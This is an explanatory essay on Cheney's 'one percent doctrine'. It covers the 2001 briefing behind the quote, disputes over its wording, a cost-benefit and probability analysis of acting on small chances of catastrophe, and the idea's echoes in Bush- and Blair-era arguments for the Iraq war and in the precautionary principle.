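# The one percent doctrine and acting on small probabilities of catastrophic attack

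## What did Cheney say, and what had he just been told?

The one percent doctrine is the rule that a government that sees a one percent chance of a catastrophic attack must respond as though the danger were certain. The American journalist Ron Suskind attributed it to Dick Cheney, Vice President of the United States from 2001 to 2009. Suskind traced the rule to a remark Cheney made in late November 2001, about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, and named his book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) after it. The administration never published the rule as policy. Writers on law and risk have since used it to argue about how far a small chance of disaster can justify drastic action.

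### The briefing

In Suskind's account, George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had come to the White House Situation Room to brief Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, on a report about al-Qaeda and nuclear weapons. A few weeks before September 11, Osama bin Laden and his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri had met a retired Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, around a campfire in Kandahar, Afghanistan. In his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm*, Tenet (2007) adds that the report came from a Western intelligence service, that a second scientist named Chaudiri Abdul Majeed was there, and that the group discussed how al-Qaeda should go about building a nuclear device.

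Mahmood was an accomplished engineer with some very odd beliefs. Albright and Higgins (2002), in *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*, report that he worked on the secret centrifuge programme that produced Pakistan's highly enriched uranium, then designed the Khushab reactor, which can make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. He also wrote that sunspots had influenced the French Revolution, and that djinn, the beings of fire in the Quran, might solve the energy crisis. He left Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission in 1999. Senior officials there had reportedly worried about his public calls for Pakistan to produce enough weapon-grade material to equip other Muslim countries.

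In June 2000 Mahmood and Majeed founded Umma Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), a charity whose name means roughly "reconstruction of the Muslim community". Much of its charitable work was real. It had nearly finished a flour mill in Afghanistan, and it printed textbooks and supplied hospitals. But its board included retired military officers and engineers, it needed the Taliban government's permission to operate, and the CIA had heard before September 11 that it meant to offer al-Qaeda help with weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The head of Libyan intelligence then told a CIA officer that UTN had approached Libya too. In Tenet's version, the Libyan said UTN had tried to sell his country a nuclear weapon. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who retold Suskind's story in the London Review of Books in 2008, wrote that UTN had offered only to help build one,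 which is a much smaller offer and easier to believe.

In *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, the extract TIME printed from Suskind's book, Cheney's first reaction was that the country faced a new type of threat, a "low-probability, high-impact event", and had to deal with it in a way nobody had yet defined. He then offered a definition, saying that if there was a one percent chance that the Pakistanis were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that the point was the response, not the analysis.

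That last distinction makes the remark more than an expression of alarm. Cheney proposed that officials could go on believing the chance was small while acting as if it were large. He did not claim that the threat was certain, or ask the CIA to write that it was. As Waldron describes the practical effect, officials normally put most of their effort into finding out whether something has happened that requires a certain response. Under Cheney's rule, a significant chance that it has happened is enough to require the response, so finding out loses most of its purpose. The one percent thus works as an action threshold, a level of probability or evidence at which a set response is meant to follow.

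### The mood in November 2001

Officials in Washington were expecting a second wave of attacks, and several events that autumn made a nuclear or biological attack seem possible. Someone had mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a leading American researcher on biological weapons, but in November 2001 it was natural to suspect al-Qaeda. On November 8 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent", and al-Zawahiri told the same journalist that 30 million dollars would buy a suitcase bomb on the Central Asian black market. Peter Bergen, who recounts the interview for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, regards both claims as baseless psychological warfare.

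Kabul fell on November 13, and reporters who searched UTN's headquarters there found drawings that seemed to show how a high-altitude balloon could spread anthrax or cyanide. They also found a bag of white powder that evidently contained no biological agent. Around the same time, according to Tenet, foreign intelligence services passed on rumours that a small nuclear device was already in the United States and on its way to New York. The Department of Energy quietly sent radiation detectors to the city. Cheney was spending much of his time away from the President, at an "undisclosed location", so that one strike could not kill them both.

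This helps explain why Cheney's listeners, according to Tenet, found the remark sensible. It doesn't make it more likely that a retired reactor designer had given al-Qaeda a bomb.

### How reliable is the quotation?

Suskind was not in the room when Cheney spoke. He told Democracy Now! that more than a hundred people across the government had helped him with *The One Percent Doctrine*, and he discouraged the idea that Tenet was a main source. He did not say who had given him Cheney's words.

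Suskind has also not always repeated Cheney's words in the same form. When he read the passage aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the one percent chance was that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda with a nuclear weapon. In the Democracy Now! interview, it was that terrorists had received WMD of any kind, from anyone. He gave The American Prospect the narrower wording, then added the broader one as his own explanation. The South China Morning Post's review, *The One Percent Doctrine*, left out "in terms of our response", so Cheney seems to be telling people what to believe. These look like ordinary slips in repeating a good line, but they matter because the broad version covers many more situations than the narrow one.

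Tenet's memoir is the best check, since Tenet was present. He confirms the one percent figure and the gist but differs on nearly everything else. He writes that the President was also there, along with Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who ran the CIA's work on WMD, and an analyst he calls Kevin K. Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. The analyst answered that it probably did not, "but I can't assure you they don't." Cheney replied that if there was a one percent chance, "you have to pursue it as if it were true."

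"Pursue" is a weaker word than Suskind's "treat it as a certainty". An intelligence agency pursues a lead by investigating it, and few people would object to the CIA investigating a one percent chance of a terrorist bomb as hard as it could. Tenet reads the remark roughly this way. He thinks critics have misinterpreted it, and that Cheney never meant officials to ignore contrary evidence or apply the rule to every national security threat. But Tenet also wants more than investigation. He writes that with WMD in terrorist hands, "conventional risk assessments no longer applied", and the government had to rule out any possibility of terrorists succeeding. That position is close to what the critics in Suskind's account object to, though it covers a narrower set of threats.

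Tenet is an imperfect witness. His book came out a year after Suskind's had made the line famous, so his memory was not fresh. *Greek Tragedy*, a review in The National Interest, called the book a defensive memoir, though one basically on target about al-Qaeda. Tenet also has a poor record on remembered remarks. The Columbia Journalism Review followed his accounts of whether he had called the evidence on Iraqi weapons a "slam dunk". He questioned the quotation in 2004, admitted to the phrase in 2005, and by Suskind's book in 2006 did not remember saying it. Still, if he were merely echoing Suskind, he would probably have kept Suskind's wording and list of those present, and he did not. He also accepts that Cheney made the remark while disputing what it meant, which counts in favour of its authenticity.

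Cheney used similar language in public and showed the same impatience with waiting. In a September 2002 television interview that The New York Times later quoted, he said Americans tended to wait until they had weighed all the evidence, when in fact "we have 10 percent, 20 percent, 30 percent". He was talking about Iraq, and his percentages described the share of the evidence in hand, not the probability of an attack.

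It seems safe to say, then, that Cheney said something about a one percent chance and about acting as if it were true. His exact words are uncertain, and so is the claim that he was laying down a general policy. Suskind writes that the remark became a standard for the administration's actions for years, and that people inside the government came to call it the "one percent rule" or the "Cheney doctrine". That is his interpretation of later events, and it needs evidence from those events.

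### What happened to the lead

Pakistan had detained Mahmood and Majeed on October 23, a month before Cheney spoke, along with the rest of UTN's board. It did so at American request. The questioning went badly. Tenet complains that the Pakistani interrogators deferred to the men as distinguished scientists and let them go home every evening.

President Bush sent Tenet to Islamabad the day after the briefing. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, objected that these were "men hiding in caves" and that his experts thought a bomb was well beyond their abilities. Tenet told him the experts were wrong and asked him to investigate UTN more aggressively, look into certain people in the Pakistani army and intelligence service, and take an inventory of the country's nuclear material. Musharraf agreed, and American specialists arrived with polygraphs. Mahmood confirmed the August meeting and produced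 a rough hand-drawn bomb design that he had shown to al-Qaeda's leaders. He said he had told bin Laden that the hard part was getting the fissile material, uranium or plutonium. Bin Laden had asked what would happen if al-Qaeda already had it, and Mahmood could not tell whether the question was hypothetical.

On December 20 Bush put UTN, Mahmood and Majeed on the American list of supporters of terrorism and froze their assets, and the UN Security Council followed. Pakistan had concluded that the two men had broken their secrecy oath, but in late January 2002 it decided not to try them because it feared embarrassment and the exposure of nuclear secrets in court. The scientists went home, where they lived under something close to house arrest.

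Mahmood gave a different account in March 2002, saying that he had asked bin Laden for 3 million dollars for development projects and had not discussed nuclear weapons at all. His son contradicted this, telling the Associated Press that bin Laden had asked for help with a bomb and that his father had refused (*Bin Laden sought Pakistani's help to make nuclear weapons*, Lawrence Journal-World). Mahmood had by then failed about half a dozen lie detector tests, which he blamed on his age and health.

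Albright and Higgins did not believe him. They thought he had probably told al-Qaeda the steps for making a nuclear weapon, the equipment it needed and where to look for suppliers, and that he would have kept helping if the September 11 attacks had not brought down the Taliban. But they concluded that the scientists had not enabled al-Qaeda to make a nuclear weapon by October 2001, even if it had obtained the fissile material, and they called its programme "rather primitive". Some years later, Bergen found no evidence that al-Qaeda's pursuit of a nuclear weapon had ever gone beyond talk.

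Whether the one percent possibility was true depends on which possibility is meant. Pakistani scientists had very likely given al-Qaeda some help, and the CIA had good grounds to think so before the briefing began, but al-Qaeda did not have a bomb. No analyst in either account offers one percent as an estimate of anything. The number was Cheney's, and it seems to have meant "small, but not zero".

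The response to the Mahmood lead was also fairly ordinary, consisting of a flight to Islamabad, tougher interrogations, an inventory and a freeze on bank accounts. An official who had never heard of Cheney's rule and thought there was a one in twenty chance of a real plot could have ordered all of it.

### Some terms

Arguments about larger responses, and above all about war, need a few distinctions.

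Pre-emptive war means striking first against an attack that is about to happen, as when a country bombs enemy aircraft that are fuelling for a raid that night. Preventive war means striking first against a threat that may develop later, as when a country bombs a laboratory that might produce a weapon in five years. A country waging preventive war has much less evidence that it will be attacked, and usually has more time to try something else.

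Officials who act on uncertain evidence can respond to a threat that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). Bergen gives an example of a false positive from London in early 2003, when police arrested a group of men for an alleged plot with the poison ricin. At the trial two years later, a government scientist testified that the men had never had any ricin and that a faulty test result had started the scare. The Pakistani interrogators came close to a false negative when they accepted Mahmood's first denials. Lowering the threshold for action reduces false negatives but increases false positives, unless the evidence also improves.

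The target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one the measure creates or increases. Lengthy testing of a new drug protects patients from side effects (the target risk), but people who needed the drug may die waiting for it (the countervailing risk). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Worst-Case Scenarios* Waldron was reviewing, calls countervailing risks "substitute risks". Tenet's trip carried a risk of this kind. UTN had friends among Pakistani officers who opposed Musharraf, so American pressure that weakened him at home might have strengthened the people most willing to share nuclear secrets.

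Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a bomb in a city would kill 100,000 people and the chance of it is one percent, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,000 deaths. A government can justify a great deal of effort to reduce that loss without exaggerating the one percent chance.

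## What does treating a one percent chance as a certainty do to a decision?

Responding to a one percent chance as if it were a certainty could mean sending an investigator or an army. Officials can interpret the rule in three ways, and some distort a decision more than others.

### Three readings of the rule

On the mildest reading, the rule is about investigation. An agency that sees a one percent chance gives the lead the same people, money and urgency as it would if it believed the story. This is roughly how Tenet took the remark. The agency spends money on salaries and air fares and loses some goodwill in Islamabad, but it can drop the lead if the story proves false.

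On a stricter reading, a government must act once the probability reaches one percent. Suskind described the rule this way to The American Prospect, saying that it separated analysis from action and made "mere suspicion" the standard. Read this way, the rule does not specify how much the government should do.

On the strongest reading of the doctrine, the government responds to a one percent chance as it would to a certainty. If it would bomb a laboratory that was certainly building a weapon for terrorists, it would also bomb one that had only a one percent chance of doing so. Cheney's words, at least as Suskind reports them, fit this reading best.

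In *Who's Counting*, his column for ABC News, the mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006) applied the rule to imagined everyday situations. A young man in a bar notices another man staring hard at him, estimates a one percent chance that the man will shoot him, and shoots first. A doctor sees a woman who has had a sore throat and fatigue for months, and orders chemotherapy because the chance of cancer is at least one percent and more tests would take too long.

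Paulos states the rule as a threshold ("if at least 1 percent, then act"), but I don't think the threshold is what makes his examples absurd.

A man who moved to the far end of the bar because of a one percent chance of being shot would be acting sensibly, and so would a doctor who ordered a blood test because of a one percent chance of disease. It would be absurd for either to respond as if the danger were certain, and most of the trouble with Cheney's rule comes from this mistake.

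### The ordinary test

A government deciding whether a measure is worth taking can compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. It should act if

p × r × L > C + K

Here p is the probability of the attack if the government does nothing, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, and L is the loss if the attack succeeds. C is the cost of the measure, and K is the expected harm the measure itself does. For airport security, for example, K includes the extra road deaths that result when queues lead some travellers to drive instead of fly. One estimate puts these at 500 or more a year in the United States.

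That estimate appears in work by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they measure the benefit of security spending by multiplying the same three quantities, p, r and L. In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern and the law professor Jonathan Wiener use a slightly fuller test that also counts a measure's side benefits, such as freeing a country from a dictator.

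Comparing deaths with spending requires a single unit, and the choice of unit can tilt the result. Two tables of war costs in Stern and Wiener's article use a value of 6.5 million dollars for an American life and 3.5 million for an Iraqi life. At 6.5 million dollars per life, a programme costing 65 billion dollars is equivalent to 10,000 American deaths. Using the lower value for Iraqi lives reduces the measured harm of Iraqi deaths by almost half compared with using the American value.

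Setting p to 1 instead of 0.01 multiplies the left side of the test by 100 and leaves C and K unchanged. For example, Mueller and Stewart took the extra 75 billion dollars a year that American governments were spending on domestic security by 2009 and generously assumed that it removed 45 percent of the risk of an attack. They put the loss from a nuclear bomb at Grand Central station in New York at 5 trillion dollars. If the chance of that attack is one percent a year, the spending has a net loss of about 53 billion dollars a year, but if the chance is 100 percent, it has a net gain of 2,175 billion. The spending breaks even at one such attack every 30 years, or about 3.3 percent a year.

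The security analyst Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, applies Schneier's criticism to Cheney and complains that such thinking covers only half of the cost-benefit equation. Inflating p and forgetting K are separate mistakes. An official who inflates p but still counts K will refuse a war that would kill enough people, whereas one who forgets K will approve any action. Cheney's words commit him only to inflating p, but that makes it easy to forget K, because costs look trivial beside a supposedly certain catastrophe.

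The test also shows that establishing that a threat is real isn't enough to justify a particular response, since, as Stern and Wiener point out, the response may do more harm than it prevents. Responding to an uncertain threat may be justified if the expected reduction in risk is large enough.

### Inspections or invasion

Stern and Wiener give the example of a WMD attack that has a one percent chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, more than the September 11 attacks caused. Doing nothing about a risk that size would be very hard to defend.

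Suppose a government looks only one year ahead and must choose between inspections and an invasion. Inspections would remove 60 percent of the risk and kill nobody, while an invasion would remove 90 percent and kill 30,000 people. These figures are invented, though 30,000 is close to the early estimates of Iraqi deaths that Stern and Wiener collected. For simplicity, the example leaves out financial costs and counts every life equally.

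If the chance of an attack is one percent, inspections save 0.01 × 0.6 × 500,000, or 3,000 expected lives. The invasion saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 500,000, or 4,500 expected lives, but it kills 30,000 people, for a net loss of 25,500. If officials treat the attack as certain, inspections appear to save 300,000 lives and the invasion a net 420,000, so they invade.

| Chance of attack | Net lives saved by inspections | Net lives saved by invasion |
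| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3,000 | −25,500 |
| 6.7% | 20,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 40% | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| 100% | 300,000 | 420,000 |

Invading is better than doing nothing only if the chance of attack is above about 6.7 percent, and better than inspecting only if it is above 20 percent. Advocates of a drastic measure often compare it with doing nothing, which in this example makes the probability needed to justify war look a third as high as it is.

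The table uses the chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people, not the chance that the weapons exist. Waldron, in the London Review of Books, guessed that people who sincerely believed Iraq might have WMD would have put the chance at one in three or one in five. Those are chances that the weapons exist, so they can't be looked up directly in the table, though they seem to fall in the part where invasion does at least as well as inspections. If the weapons had a one in three chance of existing, and there was then a one in thirty chance that terrorists would get them and use them successfully, the chance of the attack would be about 1.1 percent. Cheney's original one percent has the same problem, since it was the chance of Pakistani help, not of an attack.

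A defender of the rule could reply that 500,000 deaths in one attack are worse than 500,000 deaths scattered over many years and places. Stern and Wiener suggest adding a "catastrophe premium" to account for this. They think people might mind a one percent chance of losing 500,000 lives at once more than 5,000 separate deaths, or perhaps even 50,000. The upper figure means counting each death in the attack ten times as heavily. With that weighting, and a one percent chance of attack, invading would be better than doing nothing but worse than inspections. Invading would be better than inspections only with a weighting of more than 20. Treating a one percent chance as a certainty has the same effect as a weighting of 100, but doesn't require anyone to state or defend that number.

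The better objection is that the example covers only one year. If the chance would otherwise stay at one percent a year, and a single invasion permanently cut it by 90 percent, invading would become better than doing nothing after about seven years and better than inspections after about twenty. The case for invading is stronger if the threat is growing. Stern and Wiener quote Kenneth Pollack, who advocated invading Iraq and argued that the choice was between war now, at a significant cost, and war later, at a cost that might be unimaginable.

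That argument is legitimate, but it uses the actual one percent probability and doesn't treat it as a certainty. It does assume that the invasion's benefits would last for decades and that its death toll would not exceed 30,000, and both are hard to know in advance. Waiting a year while inspectors work would mean only 1,500 more expected deaths from an attack than invading would, and the government could look at the evidence again at the end of the year.

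### What happens to evidence

Suppose an intelligence agency has a test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not the threat is real. Out of 10,000 leads that each have a one percent chance of being real, about 100 are real and 9,900 are not. The test flags 90 of the real ones and 990 of the others, so only 90 of the 1,080 flagged leads, or 8.3 percent, are real. Only 10 of the 8,920 leads it clears, or about 0.11 percent, are real.

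So even after a good test "confirms" a threat, a government can still be fairly sure that the threat is not there. The result is still very useful, because a flagged lead is about 74 times as likely to be real as a cleared one. In the example above, a positive result makes invasion better than doing nothing, though still worse than inspections. A second positive result from an independent test would raise the chance to 45 percent, making invasion the best choice. That calculation depends on the tests being independent, and two intelligence reports from the same informant are closer to one report than two.

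If the government could only invade or do nothing, a single test would save an expected 810 lives. The best choice without the test is to do nothing. A government that had the test would invade only after a positive result, which occurs 10.8 percent of the time, and invading would then save an expected net 7,500 lives.

An official who sets p to 1 cannot learn anything from the test, because no result from a fallible test can change a probability of 100 percent. Cheney did let officials believe that the chance was small, so a careful follower of his rule could stand down after a negative result, which lowers the chance to 0.11 percent, below the threshold. But a positive result would not change the response, since the full response is already under way at one percent.

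The technical author Charles Petzold (2006) argued in *Summer Reading* that the effect would be worse in practice, because a government that has committed enormous resources to a hunch has to ignore evidence against it. Something like this may have happened after UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 and did not find WMD. According to Stern and Wiener, American intelligence agencies treated the lack of findings as unpersuasive.

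The agencies were partly right, because inspectors can miss a well-hidden weapon, but a search that finds nothing still makes it less likely that weapons exist. If inspectors would find real weapons only half the time, one such search cuts a one percent chance to about 0.5 percent, and further searches cut it again if they look in new places and also find nothing.

### The trouble with one number

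A threat with a 0.9 percent chance of killing 500,000 people has an expected loss of 4,500 deaths, and a threat with a one percent chance has an expected loss of 5,000. The second deserves slightly more effort than the first, but under Cheney's rule it gets the full response, while the first gets whatever officials would ordinarily do. The decision can therefore depend on a difference that nobody can measure when judging the intentions of a secretive group.

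Treating a one percent chance as a certainty can also make a decision depend on what officials already want. Petzold noted that almost any hunch has a one percent chance of being right, which makes the threshold very easy to meet. Suskind seems to have agreed, writing of evidence, in a passage Paulos quotes, that "the bar was set so low that the word itself almost didn't apply."

Officials following the rule respond the same way to any chance of one percent or more. A 40 percent chance of the same attack has an expected loss of 200,000 deaths, 40 times the loss at one percent. In the example, officials would invade in both cases, even though invading is the right choice at 40 percent and a terrible one at one percent.

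The doctrine can lead officials to do too little about threats with less than a one percent chance of happening. Paulos points out that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have much less than a one percent chance of catching. This is sensible because vaccines are cheap and rarely do harm. He also imagines a gambler who bets his house on rolling a 12 with two dice because the chance, 1 in 36 or almost 3 percent, is above one percent. Better intelligence would not help the gambler, since he already knows the odds exactly. His mistake is that he ignores them when deciding how much to bet.

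Rearranging the ordinary test gives a separate threshold for each measure. A measure is worth taking if

p > (C + K) ÷ (r × L)

If an inquiry imposes a burden equivalent to the loss of one life and removes one percent of the risk of an attack that would kill 500,000 people, it is worth making when the chance of attack is above 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. The invasion in the example is justified only if that chance is above 6.7 percent, even if the only alternative is to do nothing. A one percent threshold would therefore rule out some worthwhile inquiries and permit an unjustified invasion, and no other single threshold would suit both decisions.

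### A hundred threats at once

Governments face many threats at once. If 100 independent threats each have a one percent chance of being real, then on average one is real, and there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is. A government that ignored them all because each was unlikely would probably be making a serious mistake.

But answering each one in full, with an invasion, would be much worse. If each real threat would kill 500,000 people and each invasion would kill 30,000, the 100 invasions would kill 3 million people to prevent an expected 450,000 deaths. Inspecting all 100 would prevent an expected 300,000 deaths and kill nobody. Even a very powerful government could carry out only a few invasions, not 100. Paulos thought the problem especially frightening in international conflicts, because somebody will misjudge a huge number of threats as meeting the one percent threshold.

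A government that can't answer every threat has to rank them. Under Cheney's rule, every threat above one percent counts as certain, so officials can still rank threats by how many people they would kill, but not by how likely they are. Waldron describes what this might look like. American officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding messages in the pixels of electronic photographs, and soldiers flooded Grand Central station at various times in 2003 because of this suspicion. The theory turned out to have almost no basis. Waldron compares the security services to a man who can't order his priorities and has to race off in every direction at once.

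The Department of Homeland Security made a milder version of this mistake when it scored possible targets. According to Mueller and Stewart, it often gave a target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target that scored 70 and 0 would outrank one that scored 40 and 20, even though nobody was going to attack the first. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because a likelihood of zero makes the whole risk zero. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) traces this method to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who set it out in 1711.

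Some critics thought the administration's real fault was applying the rule to a few threats and ignoring it for the rest. In *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum*, the pseudonymous blogger Anonymous Liberal (2006) did not think it crazy to take a one percent chance of a nuclear attack very seriously. But he noted that, more than four years after Cheney's remark, the government still inspected only a small share of the shipping containers entering American ports, the most likely route for a bomb. He also argued that responding to one threat changes the odds of others because it ties up troops, money and attention.

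Paulos made a similar complaint about climate change in a column excerpted in the blog post *One in a hundred* (2006). He wrote that the administration's companion rule on that issue was not to act on any probability below 99 percent, and that ideology determined whether it used this rule or the one percent rule.

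## How did the same reasoning enter official strategy?

During 2002 senior Bush administration officials began to argue in public that it was too dangerous for the United States to wait for proof of a threat. By September the argument was in the National Security Strategy, and in 2004 Tony Blair, the British Prime Minister, used a version of it to defend the invasion of Iraq. Nobody mentioned one percent or credited Cheney, so the resemblance doesn't show that officials got the idea from him.

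### What officials said

At a NATO *Press Conference* in Brussels on June 6, 2002, Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, explained why proof might be missing. He had gone back through the intelligence on important countries and found that agencies had missed significant events for two, four or six years, and in some cases up to thirteen. He concluded that there were "unknown unknowns" besides the gaps officials knew about, and that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." A slide he prepared for the other defence ministers that day read, "Absolute proof cannot be precondition for action."

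Rumsfeld was partly right, since failing to find a secret programme doesn't tell a government much if its agencies usually miss them. But finding nothing still slightly lowers the chance that one exists, as with the UN inspectors' searches, and his slogan doesn't account for that.

The White House published its new strategy that September. In the introduction, President Bush promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, argues that deterrence had worked in the Cold War because the Soviet Union was cautious. It was less likely to work against the leaders of "rogue states", who gambled with their people's lives, and it would fail against terrorists who wanted to die and had no country to retaliate against. Such enemies could also hide WMD and use them without warning. The White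 House concluded that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for anticipatory action, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack.

In the full sentence, the words "even if uncertainty remains" refer only to when and where an enemy known to be planning an attack will strike, though quoted alone they sound very like Cheney. He was talking about uncertainty over whether the threat existed. The White House also promised to weigh the consequences of its actions, said it would not use force in every case, and told other countries not to use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression". The strategy as written was therefore milder than the one percent doctrine. But it blurred the important distinction between pre-emptive and preventive war by using the word "preemptively" for attacks on threats that had not yet formed, which are preventive.

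Three weeks later, a few days before Congress voted on authorising force, Bush applied the argument to Iraq. In *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*, Bush (2002) said, "Facing clear evidence of peril, we cannot wait for the final proof," because that proof could be a mushroom cloud. He also said the country had "every reason to assume the worst", which is probably the closest any of these statements comes to Cheney's remark.

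Bush's speech makes two arguments that need different evidence. He said that the United States knew Iraq had dangerous weapons ("and we do"), and that it had to act even though it didn't know how close Iraq was to a nuclear bomb. A listener who doubted the first argument could still accept the second. Bush called waiting "the riskiest of all options". Some people worried that removing Saddam Hussein might make things worse, and he answered that the situation "could hardly get worse" for world security, which amounts to setting K, the harm done by the measure itself, close to zero.

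Blair spoke in his Sedgefield constituency on March 5, 2004, when searchers had spent almost a year in Iraq without finding WMD. In the speech, *This may be the law, but should it be?*, Blair (2004) argued that September 11 had altered "the balance of risk", though it had not created the threat from Saddam. He listed what was known about al-Qaeda's ambitions, including the advice bin Laden took from at least two Pakistani scientists, presumably Mahmood and Majeed. Unlike Bush, he conceded that nothing might have happened without the war. Saddam might have changed his plans or never used his weapons, and terrorists might never have got hold of any. But Blair said this was a risk "I simply am not prepared to run."

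Like Cheney, all three men treated waiting as the greater danger and were willing to act on incomplete evidence, but they gave no probability. Although Cheney's figure of one percent was arbitrary, by using it he at least acknowledged that the chance was small. An audience that hears only about "risk" and "uncertainty" can't tell whether the speaker means a one percent chance or a ninety percent chance, and the ordinary test gives very different answers for the two.

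In *The Terrible "Ifs"* (2008), the security scholar Benjamin Friedman found the same gap throughout American defence planning. The Pentagon's 2005 strategy called uncertainty the "defining characteristic" of the time. Its 2006 review listed terrorists, failed states, rogue states and large militaries like China's as threats. It recommended preparing for them all but did not estimate how likely any of them was to cause harm.

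### Who had to prove what

A country that strikes first in self-defence has traditionally had to show that its enemy was about to attack. During the 1990s, as Stern and Wiener describe, the United States and the UN Security Council likewise had to find evidence of Iraqi WMD before taking further action. The Bush and Blair governments reversed this. "The burden of proof lies with Saddam Hussein," said Ari Fleischer, the White House press secretary, in December 2002. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, built his speech to the Security Council in February 2003 around the same idea. Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under President Clinton, said that everybody believed it, so the view was not only a Republican one.

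There were decent reasons to put the burden of proof on Iraq. It had agreed to destroy its WMD as a condition of ending the 1991 Gulf War, and it knew better than anyone else whether it had done so. For much the same reason, regulators make drug companies show that a new drug is safe. Stern and Wiener accept that putting the burden on the party with the information can be a sensible way to obtain that information.

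But a drug company can hand over trial results, whereas Iraq had to show that there were no weapons anywhere in the country. Blair unintentionally explained how hard that was in 2004, when he defended the failure to find any by saying that Iraq was twice the size of the United Kingdom and had 130 ammunition storage areas, some of them covering 50 square miles. An occupying army could not settle the question in 11 months, so Saddam could hardly have convinced a sceptic in Washington.

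Almost anything Iraq did would also have counted against it. Stern and Wiener argue that if Saddam had handed over some weapons, governments would have suspected him of hiding more, and if he had insisted there were none, they would have accused him of stonewalling. The anthrax Bush described in Cincinnati is an example. Iraq had admitted making more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other biological agents, and inspectors concluded that it had probably made two to four times that amount. Bush called this a massive stockpile "that has never been accounted for". To account for it, Iraq would have had to prove it had destroyed material that might have existed only in the inspectors' estimate. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, later complained that the Bush administration had taken "unaccounted for" to mean "existing".

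Rumsfeld thought opponents of war would also treat any inspection result as support for their position. In January 2003 he pointed out that they were making much of the inspectors' failure to find a "smoking gun", and that if the inspectors had found new evidence, the argument might have been that inspections were working and needed more time (Rumsfeld's *DoD News Briefing*). That's a fair complaint about people who would have opposed the war whatever happened. But the argument for more time would have been reasonable, because finding a hidden weapon would make it more likely that Iraq had others and would also show that inspectors could find them.

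There was no agreement on what would count as passing. Blair seems to have seen this. He said in the Sedgefield speech that Saddam might have given way to a tough UN ultimatum "listing clearly what he had to do", but the Security Council never agreed on one.

### Precaution under another name

Stern and Wiener's main claim about the strategy is that it applied the precautionary principle to terrorism. This principle is a family of rules, most familiar from environmental policy, holding that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Strong versions require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. The best-known statement of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Under the declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific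 certainty" is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

The likeness to the 2002 strategy extends to the rhetoric. At West Point in June 2002, Bush said that a country that waited for threats to "fully materialize" would have waited too long. The same year Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that people who smell smoke don't wait until the house is burning down. Joe Kaplinsky noticed the likeness in *Precaution goes to war*, before the strategy came out. He suggested that Republicans were too embarrassed to use the word "precaution", and wondered how long it would be before there was a "precautionary war" in Iraq.

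The Rio text, however, covers only cost-effective measures and doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe. The demand that Iraq prove its innocence resembles the strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which a company must show that its chemical is harmless before selling it.

The French economist Olivier Godard objected to the comparison, arguing that the Iraq war did not fit developed versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one the European Commission set out in February 2000. Those versions require governments to assess the risk scientifically, respond in proportion to it, compare costs and benefits, and treat the measure as provisional. Stern and Wiener reply that the strategy and the war match more aggressive versions, which have none of these requirements. They say this is why they want governments to add such analysis to decisions about terrorism.

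I think both sides are right, and Godard could accept the reply and keep most of his argument. The Iraq war can be evidence against the strong versions of the principle without being evidence against the Commission's. The requirement that a measure be provisional matters particularly here because an invasion, unlike a ban on a food additive, can't be reversed when better evidence comes in.

Stern and Wiener also wrote that the left tends to favour precaution on health and the environment and to oppose it in defence, while the right does the reverse. When the United States announced its strategy, Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, asked the UN General Assembly whether there were "new and definite findings and facts". European Greens usually regard a demand for such evidence as an obstacle when industry makes it about food safety. Bush had opposed the Kyoto Protocol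 on global warming by citing the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge", and the official in charge of his regulatory policy compared the precautionary principle to a unicorn.

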